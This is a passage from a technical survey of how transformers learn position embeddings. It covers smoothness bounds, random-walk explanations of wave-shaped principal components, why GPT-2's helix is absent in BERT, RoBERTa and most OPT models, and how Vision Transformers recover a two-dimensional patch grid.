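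Let G be the similarity matrix of T position means, each scaled to length 1. Song and Zhong measure its roughness with a difference taken along both axes at once:

ΔG(t, t′) = T²[G(t, t′) − G(t − 1, t′) − G(t, t′ − 1) + G(t − 1, t′ − 1)]

Repeating this operation m times gives ΔᵐG. They first extend G by its mirror image, so that there is no jump where the last position wraps round to the first. The theorem states that some matrix Gₖ, built only from the k slowest cosine waves, satisfies

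(1/T)‖G − Gₖ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)ᵐ × max|ΔᵐG|

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. If the roughness on the right stays below a fixed limit, doubling the number of waves divides the bound by 2ᵐ. A few slow waves are then enough to reproduce G closely. Because Gₖ has rank at most k, smoothness explains both the low frequencies and the small number of important directions.

Smoothness in this sense is sufficient but not necessary for slow waves to dominate the components of the similarity matrix. The similarity matrix of a random walk has a sharp ridge along its main diagonal, so its roughness grows with T and the bound becomes useless, yet slow waves still dominate. The theorem also does not explain why training produces a smooth G. Song and Zhong attribute this to the statistics of natural language, and they point to a small model trained on addition that lacks the smoothness.

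They also measured how much of GPT-2's position pattern is low-frequency. They left out the first token and used a cosine version of the two-dimensional Fourier transform. The table shows how much of the sum of the squared coefficients comes from the lowest frequencies on both axes.

| GPT-2 matrix | First 1 | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrix of the position means | 39.4% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
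| Position-to-position term | 45.9% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Full attention scores | 84.0% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The position-to-position term is as smooth as the similarity matrix, so the query-key weights do not make the pattern less smooth. The full scores are harder to interpret because a constant added to every score counts as the lowest frequency, even though it does not change the softmax output.

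The 95.4% figure understates how much else the position vectors contain, because the similarity matrix is quadratic in the vectors and the calculation then squares the matrix's coefficients. If a table had only two frequencies, a 95.4% share by this measure would correspond to 82% of the variance. The figure also doesn't distinguish a slow drift from GPT-2's helix. Song and Zhong used stretches of 512 tokens, and the helix has a wavelength of about 512 positions, so it completes about one cycle per stretch, which is slow enough to fall within the first three frequencies.

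GPT-2's learned pattern is smoother than the sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues. Song and Zhong compared the two and found that the sinusoidal encoding had a sharp spike along the main diagonal of its similarity matrix, singular values that declined more gradually, and less of its strength at low frequencies. The spike comes from the encoding's fast waves, which all line up at distance 0 and quickly fall out of phase as the distance grows. GPT-2's learned waves don't cover the same range of wavelengths.

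### Symmetry in word statistics

Karkada and colleagues look for the origin of such waves in the training text. Their theory concerns word embeddings, such as those of word2vec, which a model learns from how often words occur near each other. They consider words that share a scale, such as months or years, and assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(distance between i and j)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together. January and February would then co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as November and December. For the months, this makes the normalised co-occurrence matrix circulant, and word2vec-like models effectively learn its strongest eigenvectors. The months therefore form a circle, as the eight positions did, while years form an open curve with non-integer frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained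 on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

The months still formed a circle in the right order when all co-occurrences between them were deleted from the statistics. This test used eleven months, leaving out "May" because the word is ambiguous. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" evidently supply enough information about the time of year to produce the circle.

This theory applies to position vectors only by analogy. If every training text uses every position in the table, positions 5 and 6 occur together exactly as often as positions 5 and 900, so there is no co-occurrence pattern to learn. Distance does affect how well the token at one position predicts the token at another. This could well lead a model to learn attention scores that depend on distance, but those scores also involve the query-key matrix, and the theory gives no way to derive the shape of PPᵀ from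 them.

Two papers from October 2026 extend the theory, again to words and data rather than positions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises it to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, for example, two chords occur together nearly as often when both are transposed or inverted, and that symmetry predicts how the chords are arranged in the embedding. For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky, and spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, replace ordinary waves.

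Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2026), in *Inducing Fourier Geometry*, come closer to the question about position vectors because they impose smoothness deliberately. They trained a model on six astronomical surveys and penalised it for giving very different vectors to stars with similar temperature and surface gravity. The penalty does not specify waves, but one would expect them to appear because, among patterns of a given variance, slow waves have the smallest differences between neighbours. Along the temperature axis, the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix accounted for 92% of the off-diagonal variance in similarity, compared with 63% without the penalty and its associated weighting. A mild pull between neighbouring rows of P could have the same effect, even if the waves themselves did not help the model.

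### Waves from a random walk

A simpler explanation is that the waves come from principal component analysis, which produces them from almost any series whose neighbouring points are similar, including one generated at random. This explanation doesn't require a pull towards smoothness or a symmetry in the data.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. The similarity matrix of such a walk is, apart from an overall scale, the inverse of a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, except at one end. Applied to a wave, that matrix gives

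2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) cos(θt)

so waves are eigenvectors here as well. The factor 2(1 − cos θ) is smallest for slow waves, and taking the inverse makes those waves the strongest. In a long walk, component k completes k half-cycles and accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with the predicted Lissajous curves.

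Three components thus capture about 83% of the variance of a purely random walk, which makes the 90% for GPT-2 small much less impressive. A random process could also produce the near-uniform lengths of GPT-2's position vectors. If each step also pulls the point back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance, a walk in many dimensions settles at a nearly constant distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the origin. With α = 0.01, that distance is 7.1 step lengths, and neighbouring points have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Points D steps apart have a similarity of about 0.99ᴰ, which depends only on D. A random walk can therefore have local smoothness, approximate shift-invariance, near-uniform lengths and wave-shaped components.

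Such waves have misled researchers in other fields. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that similar maps arise when genetic similarity simply declines with distance. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post on their work, describes the same patterns in greenish warblers, a ring of neighbouring bird populations. The post adds that the migrations may still have happened, but that component maps are a poor way to establish them. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, later developed a method that models the local correlation explicitly to remove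 its effect from the maps. In neuroscience, Shinn raised the problem of phantom oscillations in 2023, and Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, concluded more broadly that a simple-looking component need not have a simple cause.

### Testing a position matrix against chance

Shuffling the rows of P is the easiest control, but it can't rule out that the waves come from smoothness alone. Shuffling destroys the waves along the position axis, which confirms that they depend on row order, but it would do the same to a random walk. It also leaves each principal component's share of the variance unchanged, because it only renumbers the same points. A high share in three components therefore cannot be evidence of order.

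Shuffled labels are still a useful baseline, because fitted patterns rarely score zero even by chance. When Storan and colleagues rotated the month embeddings to match the predicted circles, the average cosine similarity was 0.96 with the correct labels and 0.35 with shuffled ones. Kamai and colleagues retrained their model with temperature and gravity shuffled across stars, and the Toeplitz fit was still 39%.

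Before training, a position table of GPT-2 small's size with independent random entries has no preferred frequency, and its strongest component accounts for only about 0.45% of the variance. The strongest component of any trained table with smooth rows will account for much more. Comparing the two shows that training made the rows smooth, but not that it produced sinusoids for any reason beyond that smoothness.

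To address the objection, one can compare P with random walks that are equally smooth. One can set α to one minus the average cosine similarity between neighbouring rows of P, generate many walks, and compare their spectra and component plots with those of P. The random steps should also vary in the same directions as the real differences between neighbouring rows. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's result assumes many more independent directions than steps, but GPT-2 small has fewer columns than positions, and many of its largest columns are near-copies of each other. With only a few independent directions, a walk can form a loop by accident. The helix itself is unlikely to be an accident, though, because it appears in eight of nine separately trained versions of GPT-2.

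Finally, one can avoid principal components and plot the average similarity at each distance between positions. This curve needs care at long distances because few pairs contribute to it. In a table of 1,024 rows, only 124 pairs are 900 positions apart, and all compare the start of the table with its end. Centring also distorts the curve, because it forces the entries of the similarity matrix to average zero, so some must be negative even without a wave. The squared distance between rows avoids this problem, since subtracting the same vector from every row does not change it.

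### What smoothness leaves unexplained

Smoothness explains slow waves in the components, but not a similarity curve that falls and then rises again at regular distances. The eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the similarity curve, so such a rise requires a peak in the spectrum at a nonzero frequency. A random walk that is pulled back to the origin has no such peak. Its spectrum declines from the lowest frequencies, and its similarity only falls with distance.

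In the ring of eight, averaging the similarities with a wave that completes two cycles gives 1, 0.25, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at distances 0 to 4, so positions on opposite sides of the ring are more alike than direct neighbours. The eigenvalues for zero to four cycles are now 1, 0.85, 2.5, 0.15 and 0. The largest is now at two cycles, and the pair of eigenvectors with two cycles accounts for 71% of the variance after centring.

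GPT-2 small's position vectors resemble this modified ring more than a random walk. Their helix makes about two turns, which requires a sine and a cosine of two cycles each, with similar strength. A random walk's leading components would complete half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles, with rapidly declining strength. Adding a steady drift to the walk doesn't remove this mismatch, because in a long walk the drift takes up the first component and the others behave as before. The similarities between GPT-2's position vectors, computed without principal component analysis, also rise and fall periodically. The smooth curve and the low frequencies are therefore weak evidence of anything special, but the repeated turns need a further explanation.

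### Fourier power and decodable information

Even a genuine peak in the spectrum need not carry information that a model can extract. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this for number tokens in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, and computed the spectrum of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The transformer and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, both had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did a count of how often each number appears in the text.

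They then trained a linear classifier to recover a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and 0 on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10.

The spectrum does not show the difference because it only measures how far apart the groups' averages are. For numbers grouped by last digit, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics is proportional to the variance among the ten group averages, and does not depend on how widely the numbers scatter within each group. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs some of this power to beat chance, but that no amount of it guarantees success.

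In a simple case of the construction in the proof, each number is assigned the sum of its last digit and the number formed by its other digits. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, which produces a strong peak at period 10. But 39 and 93 both get the value 12, even though their last digits differ. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the variance between the group averages is 8.25, while the variance within each group is about 833, so the last digit can hardly be predicted from the value.

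The main source of scatter for position vectors is the token vector that the model adds to each one. A weak wave in directions that token vectors barely use may be easier to read than a strong wave in directions they use heavily. GPT-2 nearly separates words and positions, which helps, but we can't tell how much from the spectrum of P alone. A direct test would be to train a linear classifier to recover a wave's phase from the sum of token and position vectors, then evaluate it on positions left out of training. Held-out positions are essential because a classifier with 768 inputs can fit almost any division of 1,024 rows into two groups, even in an untrained table.

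## BERT, ALBERT, OPT and others: where the periodic pattern weakens or disappears

Many transformers with a learned position table lack periodic position vectors, so the vectors need not be periodic for a model to keep track of order. Wang and Chen saw the periodic pattern in GPT-2 but not in BERT or in RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT with much larger batches. Several models that generate text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, also lack it.

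### Recovering the position number from the vector

Wang and Chen first tested how directly each table encodes position by fitting a linear regression that predicts a position's number from its vector. They used 512 positions from each model, which is half of GPT-2's table. They measured error with five-fold cross-validation, which fits the regression on four fifths of the positions and tests it on the rest.

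In a second test, Wang and Chen used logistic regression to predict which of two positions comes first. They had wanted to predict the distance between the positions, but a linear model could not do that.

| Position vectors | Mean error, in positions | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 0.0 | 5.08% |

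Always guessing the middle position would give a mean error of 128 positions, and guessing the order at random would be wrong half the time. BERT's vectors therefore contain a fair amount of information about absolute position, although Wang and Chen write as if there were almost none.

Neither test measures periodicity. The sinusoidal encoding gets its perfect score from its slowest columns. Over 512 positions, the slowest wave turns by only about 3 degrees, so its sine column is nearly a straight line, and the regression can recover the position from it. GPT-2's helix also advances steadily along its axis, which could explain its low error even if the turns contribute nothing.

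If a linear function recovers every position exactly, subtracting its values for two positions gives their order, so a linear classifier could get every pair of sinusoidal vectors right on the order test. The 5.08% error must therefore come from how the classifier was fitted. One likely reason is that the slow sine columns span only about 0.05, so using them takes very large weights. GPT-2's better score, which Wang and Chen call surprising, may just mean that its position signal is larger.

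### Similarity without repeats

In plots of cosine similarity, the periodic pattern appears as regular bands parallel to the main diagonal for both GPT-2 and the sinusoidal encoding. BERT and RoBERTa lack this periodicity. In BERT, each vector resembles its neighbours, but Wang and Chen found no pattern they could explain at longer distances. RoBERTa looks much the same, with some additional structure near the diagonal that does not repeat.

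A wave as long as GPT-2's would complete only one cycle in BERT's table, but even a single cycle would be visible.

BERT's position vectors also spread over many more directions. The running total of their eigenvalues climbs slowly, while the totals for GPT-2 and the sinusoidal encoding climb steeply and RoBERTa's is in between. Wang and Chen take this spread as a sign of extra information, but in BERT it may just be noise, because most of its position vectors had little training.

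### The break at position 128

BERT's similarity plot has a visible break at position 128. Google trained BERT first on sequences of 128 tokens and then on sequences of 512, which Wennberg and Henter say made up only the last 10% of training. Rows 128 to 511 of the position embedding table, three quarters of the total, therefore received no gradient until the other weights had largely settled. In most of the BERT models that Wennberg and Henter plotted, the similarity matrix is much closer to shift-invariant in its first 128 rows and columns than elsewhere.

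The case-sensitive versions of BERT have a second break. Their last 128 rows appear as a block of uniform colour, which Wennberg and Henter take as a sign that these rows are almost completely untrained. Statistics for the whole table, such as BERT's mean error of 34 positions, can therefore mix rows of very different quality. Repeating the regression on the first 128 rows alone would show how much of the error comes from the undertrained part.

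Wang and Chen also trained a simplified RoBERTa with shorter blocks of text and a batch size of 256, as in BERT, whereas the full RoBERTa used batches of up to 8,192. The simplified model's similarity plot resembles BERT's without the break, and they infer that large batches produce clearer position vectors. However, the run also changed the block length, and a smaller batch means less text for the same number of steps. The missing break is consistent with the two-stage explanation, but it is weak support if the blocks were not much longer than 128 tokens.

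BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than their positional embedding tables. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that RoBERTa's higher layers appear to contain more positional information than BERT's.

### Does predicting masked words explain the difference?

BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in masked words from the context on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it. Wang and Chen argue that a masked-word model needs only local position information, because attending to nearby words is enough when it can see both sides.

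Their evidence comes from multiplying every position number by four, so that consecutive tokens receive rows 0, 4, 8 and so on. This should harm a model that relies on the similarity of direct neighbours, but leave the order of positions intact. They trained new models on Wikipedia text in blocks of 128 tokens, initialising the position vectors from BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 and all other weights randomly. The table gives perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on the larger of their two datasets.

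| Source of position vectors | Task | Normal rows | Every fourth row |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked words | 12.45 | 323.12 |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 12.61 | 14.44 |
| GPT-2 | next word | 25.83 | 25.74 |

The break at 128 probably causes much of BERT's collapse. With normal numbering, the blocks use only rows 0 to 127, which Google trained throughout pretraining. With every fourth row, 96 of the 128 rows come from the undertrained part of the table. RoBERTa, whose plot has no such break, gets only slightly worse. On the smaller dataset, the two models worsen about equally (BERT's perplexity rises from 148 to 199 and RoBERTa's from 158 to 199), so the spacing still has some effect.

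GPT-2's insensitivity to the change is also hard to interpret, because a left-to-right model barely needs position vectors. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares left-to-right and masked models trained with and without position vectors. It also tests ALiBi, which has no position vectors and instead lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The two columns below come from different models and tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

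| Position method | Masked words | Next word, 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147.18 | 22.15 |
| Learned vectors | 4.06 | 22.04 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 4.07 | 21.49 |
| ALiBi | 4.00 | 19.94 |

The masked-word model fails without position information, while the next-word model, about the size of GPT-2 small, performs almost as well without it. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask provides information about how many tokens precede each one. In a larger next-word model without position vectors, small classifiers trained on the activations could recover absolute position by the middle layers about as well as in a version with learned vectors. The kind of model with the more regular position table therefore depends on it less.

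The ALiBi results support half of Wang and Chen's explanation. ALiBi uses only the distance between tokens and gives the best masked-word score, so predicting masked words evidently does not require absolute position vectors. But it also gives the best next-word score. If distance is enough for both tasks, a difference in the information they need cannot explain why GPT-2's table became periodic and BERT's did not.

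There is another reason to expect masked-word models to use distance. *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) notes that RoBERTa's training blocks can start anywhere in a text, so a word's distance from the masked word is likely to be more useful than its absolute position. Consistent with this, *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) found RoBERTa much more robust when all position numbers shift by the same amount. But left-to-right models also usually train on blocks with arbitrary starting points, so this argument does not distinguish the two tasks either.

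How much position matters also depends on the number of masked words. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, trained BERT-style models on an artificial language whose grammar let them compute the correct probabilities with and without word order. When they masked one token per sentence, a model without position vectors did about as well as one with them, but it fell further behind as they masked more. The language had a fixed word order, and they did not test natural text. A similar experiment could check Wang and Chen's explanation by training otherwise identical models with different amounts of masking and comparing their position tables.

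Comparing the published models can't isolate the effect of the training task, because they differ in too many other ways. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia and GPT-2 on web pages, with different batch sizes and sequence lengths. BERT and RoBERTa share the masked-word task, yet their regression errors differ by 28 positions, while those of RoBERTa and GPT-2, which have different tasks, differ by only 5. On that measure, the details of training matter more than the task.

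### Transplanting the vectors into a small classifier

To see whether the differences affect performance, Wang and Chen copied each set of position vectors into a new one-layer transformer with otherwise random weights, then trained each transformer on six text classification datasets, including film reviews and question types. The average accuracies differ by at most two percentage points.

| Initial position vectors | Average accuracy |
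|---|---|
| Random | 0.780 |
| BERT | 0.787 |
| RoBERTa | 0.789 |
| GPT-2 | 0.797 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 0.798 |

GPT-2's vectors beat BERT's by one point on average, with a gap of 2.3 points on one set of film reviews and none on TREC, a collection of questions. Chance could account for much of these differences. TREC has 500 test questions, so at 85% accuracy the choice of questions alone gives a score a standard error of about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs would add to that.

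The test is also weak evidence about long waves, because its texts are short. The average length ranges from 3 tokens in one dataset to 23 in another, so most inputs use only the first few dozen rows. A wave of 512 positions completes less than a twentieth of a cycle in 23 tokens. Any advantage GPT-2's vectors have here must come from the early rows, where its helix is irregular. The position vectors also differ in magnitude, which affects how much position contributes to the sum with the token vectors. Wang and Chen found a wider gap between GPT-2 and the two masked-word models on longer texts, but they caution that the results for the longest ones may not be robust.

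GPT-2's position vectors lost their advantage over BERT's in a translation experiment, except on long sentences. The model, with a six-layer encoder and decoder, was trained on 29,000 English-German sentence pairs and scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When both halves started from trained position vectors, the model scored 35.94 with BERT's and 35.80 with GPT-2's, much better than the 32.19 it scored with random ones. On unusually long sentences, it scored 25.12 with GPT-2's vectors, 23.60 with BERT's and 18.04 with random ones.

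The trained tables all give neighbouring positions similar vectors. In *The Locality and Symmetry of Positional Encodings*, Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2023) tested this property more directly in masked-word models and found that starting from encodings that favour nearby positions, about equally on both sides, improved results on ten tasks. Local smoothness may therefore provide most of the benefit of a transplanted table, whether or not the table has a periodic pattern.

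### Shift-invariance without periodicity

A high R² in Wennberg and Henter's Toeplitz fit does not imply a periodic pattern. A table in which similarity only falls with distance can reach an R² of 1, as the sinusoidal encoding does.

By this standard, masked-word models are more orderly than the plots of BERT suggest. Wennberg and Henter plotted the dot products for BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to spot replaced words. The diagonals were approximately constant in all four, much more clearly in RoBERTa and ELECTRA than in BERT. Across the ALBERT models, R² rose from version 1 to version 2, which Google trained for longer. Both versions have the same baseline for R² because their tables have the same shape.

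Average scores on five language-understanding benchmarks rose along with R², but longer training could raise both independently, so the correlation does not show that shift-invariance improves the scores. The position vectors also have limited influence on such benchmarks. When Wennberg and Henter replaced all of ALBERT base's position vectors with their average, its score on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 83.8 to 78.8. Since removing position information altogether lowered the score by five points, making an already usable table somewhat more regular is unlikely to explain large gains.

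In *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021) continued training BERT with 13 position methods and found that the more shift-invariant ones tended to score better. But BERT's ordinary learned vectors did best at classification, although they were less shift-invariant than most of the alternatives. This may be because of the summary token at the start of each input, which BERT uses for classification. They also fed the models one repeated word, so that only position could affect attention, and measured how far the attention weights departed from shift-invariance, with 0 being perfect. The ordinary vectors scored 0.503 with the summary token and 0.014 without it, so nearly all of the irregularity came from one position with a special role, as with position 0 in GPT-2.

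They also tried giving BERT sinusoidal position vectors with learned frequencies. Compared with ordinary learned vectors, these did slightly better at finding answers in a passage and worse at classification. BERT evidently works with either kind of vector, so the lack of clear waves in the original ones is not a serious handicap.

### Left-to-right models without the pattern

Comparing only left-to-right models removes the difference in training task. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, plotted the cosine similarities of position vectors in several such families, both for every pair of positions and averaged by distance. They covered models including OPT, a general-purpose family from Meta; Galactica, a Meta family trained on academic papers; and CodeParrot, which uses GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code. They also examined versions of GPT-2 small trained only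 on neuroscience articles.

| Model | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | periodic |
| OPT-350M | periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT-125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | no regular periodic pattern |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | periodic, but different from GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | unlike both the smaller CodeParrot and GPT-2 XL |
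| GPT-2 small, neuroscience text | weak decline up to about 450 positions, a dip below zero, then a return to zero |

The OPT models are the clearest evidence against a general rule. All five share a training task and a general type of training text, yet only OPT-350M shows a periodic pattern like GPT-2's. Size alone cannot explain this, because both smaller and larger OPT models lack the pattern. In Hugging Face's software, OPT-350M is also the only one of the five that applies layer normalisation after each attention step instead of before it. That could be why it differs from the other OPT models, but it cannot explain periodic vectors in general, because GPT-2 has them and normalises before attention.

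The periodic pattern may weaken as models get larger. Galactica loses most of it between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 XL has only a loose helix in Yedidia's component plots, although Luo and Love still classify the model as periodic. All these judgements come from looking at plots, and Luo and Love note that some oscillation remains in the models that mainly show a decline. A numerical measure, such as how much average similarity rises again after its first fall, would make the comparison more reliable.

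The neuroscience models show that GPT-2 small's design does not guarantee its helix. Luo and Love examined three of them, trained on the articles with the tokens in normal, reversed and permuted order. They describe the same weak decline for all three. This is surprising for the permuted text, because permuting the tokens breaks the usual link between how close two tokens are and how strongly they are related. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from that link. The mask may contribute, because tokens at neighbouring positions can attend to almost the same set of earlier tokens whatever their order. This would explain some local smoothness, but not a wave.

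Luo and Love leave the cause of the oscillations open. They doubt that the oscillations reflect hierarchical structure in language, such as sentences and paragraphs, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They suggest that the oscillations may help a model tell distant positions apart, but may also be an artefact of training.

### In what sense the sinusoids are universal

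*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites Yamamoto and Matsuzaki's finding that RoBERTa learns sinusoidal position vectors, which help it attend to nearby tokens. This finding can be compatible with Wang and Chen's plots, despite the apparent contradiction, because a smooth table can have wave-shaped components without a periodic similarity curve. In RoBERTa, sinusoids of many frequencies could add up to a curve with a single peak at distance zero.

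The claim that transformers learn sinusoids is therefore safe only when it refers to these components. The stronger claim, that learned position vectors become similar again at regular distances, fails for BERT, RoBERTa and most of the OPT models. Eight of Yedidia's nine models have clear helices, but all nine are versions of GPT-2, so they show only that the pattern recurs reliably in similar designs trained on web text. The neuroscience models show that it can disappear when the same design is trained on different text.

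## Image and puzzle models: recovering a two-dimensional grid

Images are a stronger test than text of what a position table can learn, because a transformer takes its input as a list, and flattening an image row by row obscures its two-dimensional layout. In a grid 14 patches wide, patch 14 ends the top row and patch 15 starts the next, so they are adjacent in the list but on opposite sides of the image. Patch 15 is directly below patch 1. If training makes the vectors for patches 1 and 15 more alike than those for 14 and 15, the similarity must come from the images.

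When attention has no mask, the order of the patches in the list can't affect the learned position vectors, because the vectors start as independent random numbers and the network treats every place in the list alike. Shuffling the patches into another fixed order before training would produce the same vectors in the shuffled order, apart from chance differences. A random walk along the list can imitate much of a text model's smooth table of position vectors, but it can't produce a grid.

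### Similarity tiles in the Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, a Google model that classifies images with an almost unmodified transformer. It cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector and adds a learned position vector. At the training resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, an image forms a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel-wide patches or a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel-wide patches. The table of position vectors has one row for each patch and one for a summary token.

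They drew the similarities for the 7 × 7 grid as one tile per patch. The tile for the patch in row 2, column 5 is a 7 × 7 picture in which each cell gives the cosine similarity between that patch's position vector and that of the patch at the cell's location. The 49 tiles are also arranged in a 7 × 7 grid. Together they contain the same 2,401 numbers as an ordinary heat map of the similarity matrix with the summary token left out.

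In each tile, the brightest cell marks the patch's own location, and similarity tends to fall with distance in the image. Patches in the same row or column also have similar vectors, so each tile contains a cross.

We would expect a cross if each vector were the sum of a row part and a column part in perpendicular directions. The dot product of two vectors would then be their row similarity plus their column similarity. Suppose each of these is 1 for the same row or column, 0.5 for adjacent ones and 0 otherwise. A patch three steps to the right scores 1 because it is in the same row. A patch two steps right and two steps down scores 0, although it is slightly closer in a straight line. *Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2021) plots this effect for a fixed encoding that joins a sinusoidal row vector to a sinusoidal column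 vector. If similarity depended only on straight-line distance, each tile would contain a round spot instead of a cross.

An ordinary heat map of the same numbers would be easy to misread. Patches in the same column are a multiple of 7 places apart in the flattened list, so the heat map would have bright bands parallel to the main diagonal at those distances. The bands would look like GPT-2's periodic bands, but their spacing would only reflect the width of the grid. A Fourier transform along the list would have peaks for the same reason.

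On larger grids, Dosovitskiy and colleagues sometimes saw a sinusoidal pattern in the tiles. A wave is easier to see across 14 patches than across 7. Smoothness along each axis also favours waves, as it does in text, and *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) derives periodic components for any exactly shift-invariant encoding on a grid.

The pattern also depends on the training settings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found different similarity patterns in models trained with different hyperparameters, so a tile plot describes one trained model, not the design as a whole.

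Only the table from before fine-tuning is clean evidence that the model discovered the grid layout. Models are usually fine-tuned at a higher resolution, such as 384 × 384 pixels, which turns a 14 × 14 grid into a 24 × 24 one. The software fills the larger table by interpolating between the old vectors in two dimensions, which builds in the grid by design and makes the table smoother.

### Supplying the grid by hand

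If the model can learn the grid, providing row and column information in advance should help little. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this with 16-pixel patches. They scored each model by fitting a linear classifier to its outputs, using five labelled images per ImageNet category.

| Position information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| One learned vector per patch | 64.2% |
| Separate row and column vectors | 64.0% |
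| Relative position along the flattened list | 64.0% |

They concluded that separate row and column vectors don't help because the ordinary table already represents the two-dimensional layout. The result fits this explanation, but the test could not easily detect differences between the methods. Removing position altogether lowers accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, since each patch contains a good deal of local detail. The relative method measured distance along the list of patches, so the comparison doesn't include true two-dimensional relative position.

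The number of positions probably matters too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that all the methods do equally well because a 14 × 14 grid of patches is much easier to learn than a 224 × 224 grid of pixels. Experiments by Li and colleagues support this. They trained Reformer, a memory-saving transformer, to generate 64 × 64 images one colour value at a time, in sequences of 12,288 positions. Separate row and column vectors clearly beat a learned table with one vector per position, even though the larger table increased the model's size from 60.7 million to 73.2 million parameters. The learned table did about as well as a one-dimensional sinusoidal encoding, which has no information about rows.

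The advantage may come from sharing vectors across positions. All 64 pixels in a row use the same row vector, so every image provides many examples for training it, whereas each vector in the flattened table is learned from a single position. But the task and model differ from the Vision Transformer's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grid size.

### A pixel model with an uneven grid

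A much smaller model only partly recovered the grid. In *Long Range Arena*, a set of tests for transformers with long inputs, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer model with four heads to classify CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs in ten categories. They converted each photograph to greyscale and flattened it into a list of 1,024 pixels.

The tile plot again shows that closer pixels have more similar vectors, but the vectors preserve vertical closeness better than horizontal closeness. Flattening the image into a list cannot explain this difference, because it puts horizontal neighbours next to each other and vertical neighbours 32 places apart. Any effect of list order would therefore favour the horizontal direction.

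Tay and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, but the photographs may cause it. Sky is usually above ground, while a photograph flipped left to right is about as plausible as the original. A pixel's content is therefore easier to predict from its height than from its horizontal position. One could test this explanation by rotating all the training images by 90 degrees, which should rotate the asymmetry too. The asymmetry could also be due to chance, since the plot covers only one model.

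The model classified 42.4% of test images correctly. When Tay and colleagues added two-dimensional relative position, accuracy rose to 61.7%. Unlike the Vision Transformer, this model improved a lot when given the grid, which makes sense if its own table captured the grid poorly.

### Rows and columns inside the network

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) traces position information beyond the input table using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models with a position table, the method recovers row-specific and column-specific features that causally affect the model. This supports reading the crosses in the tiles as separate row and column information. Models with rotary encoding have no such table and build position information inside attention.

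A model can lose the grid in its later layers even when the input table has one. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) estimates the part of the activations that depends on position and plots its principal components layer by layer. In a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images, the 196 positions collapse towards a one-dimensional curve by the middle layers. In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, they stay on a nearly flat sheet throughout. Training on a single label per image may do little to preserve exact locations, though the two models also differ in other ways.

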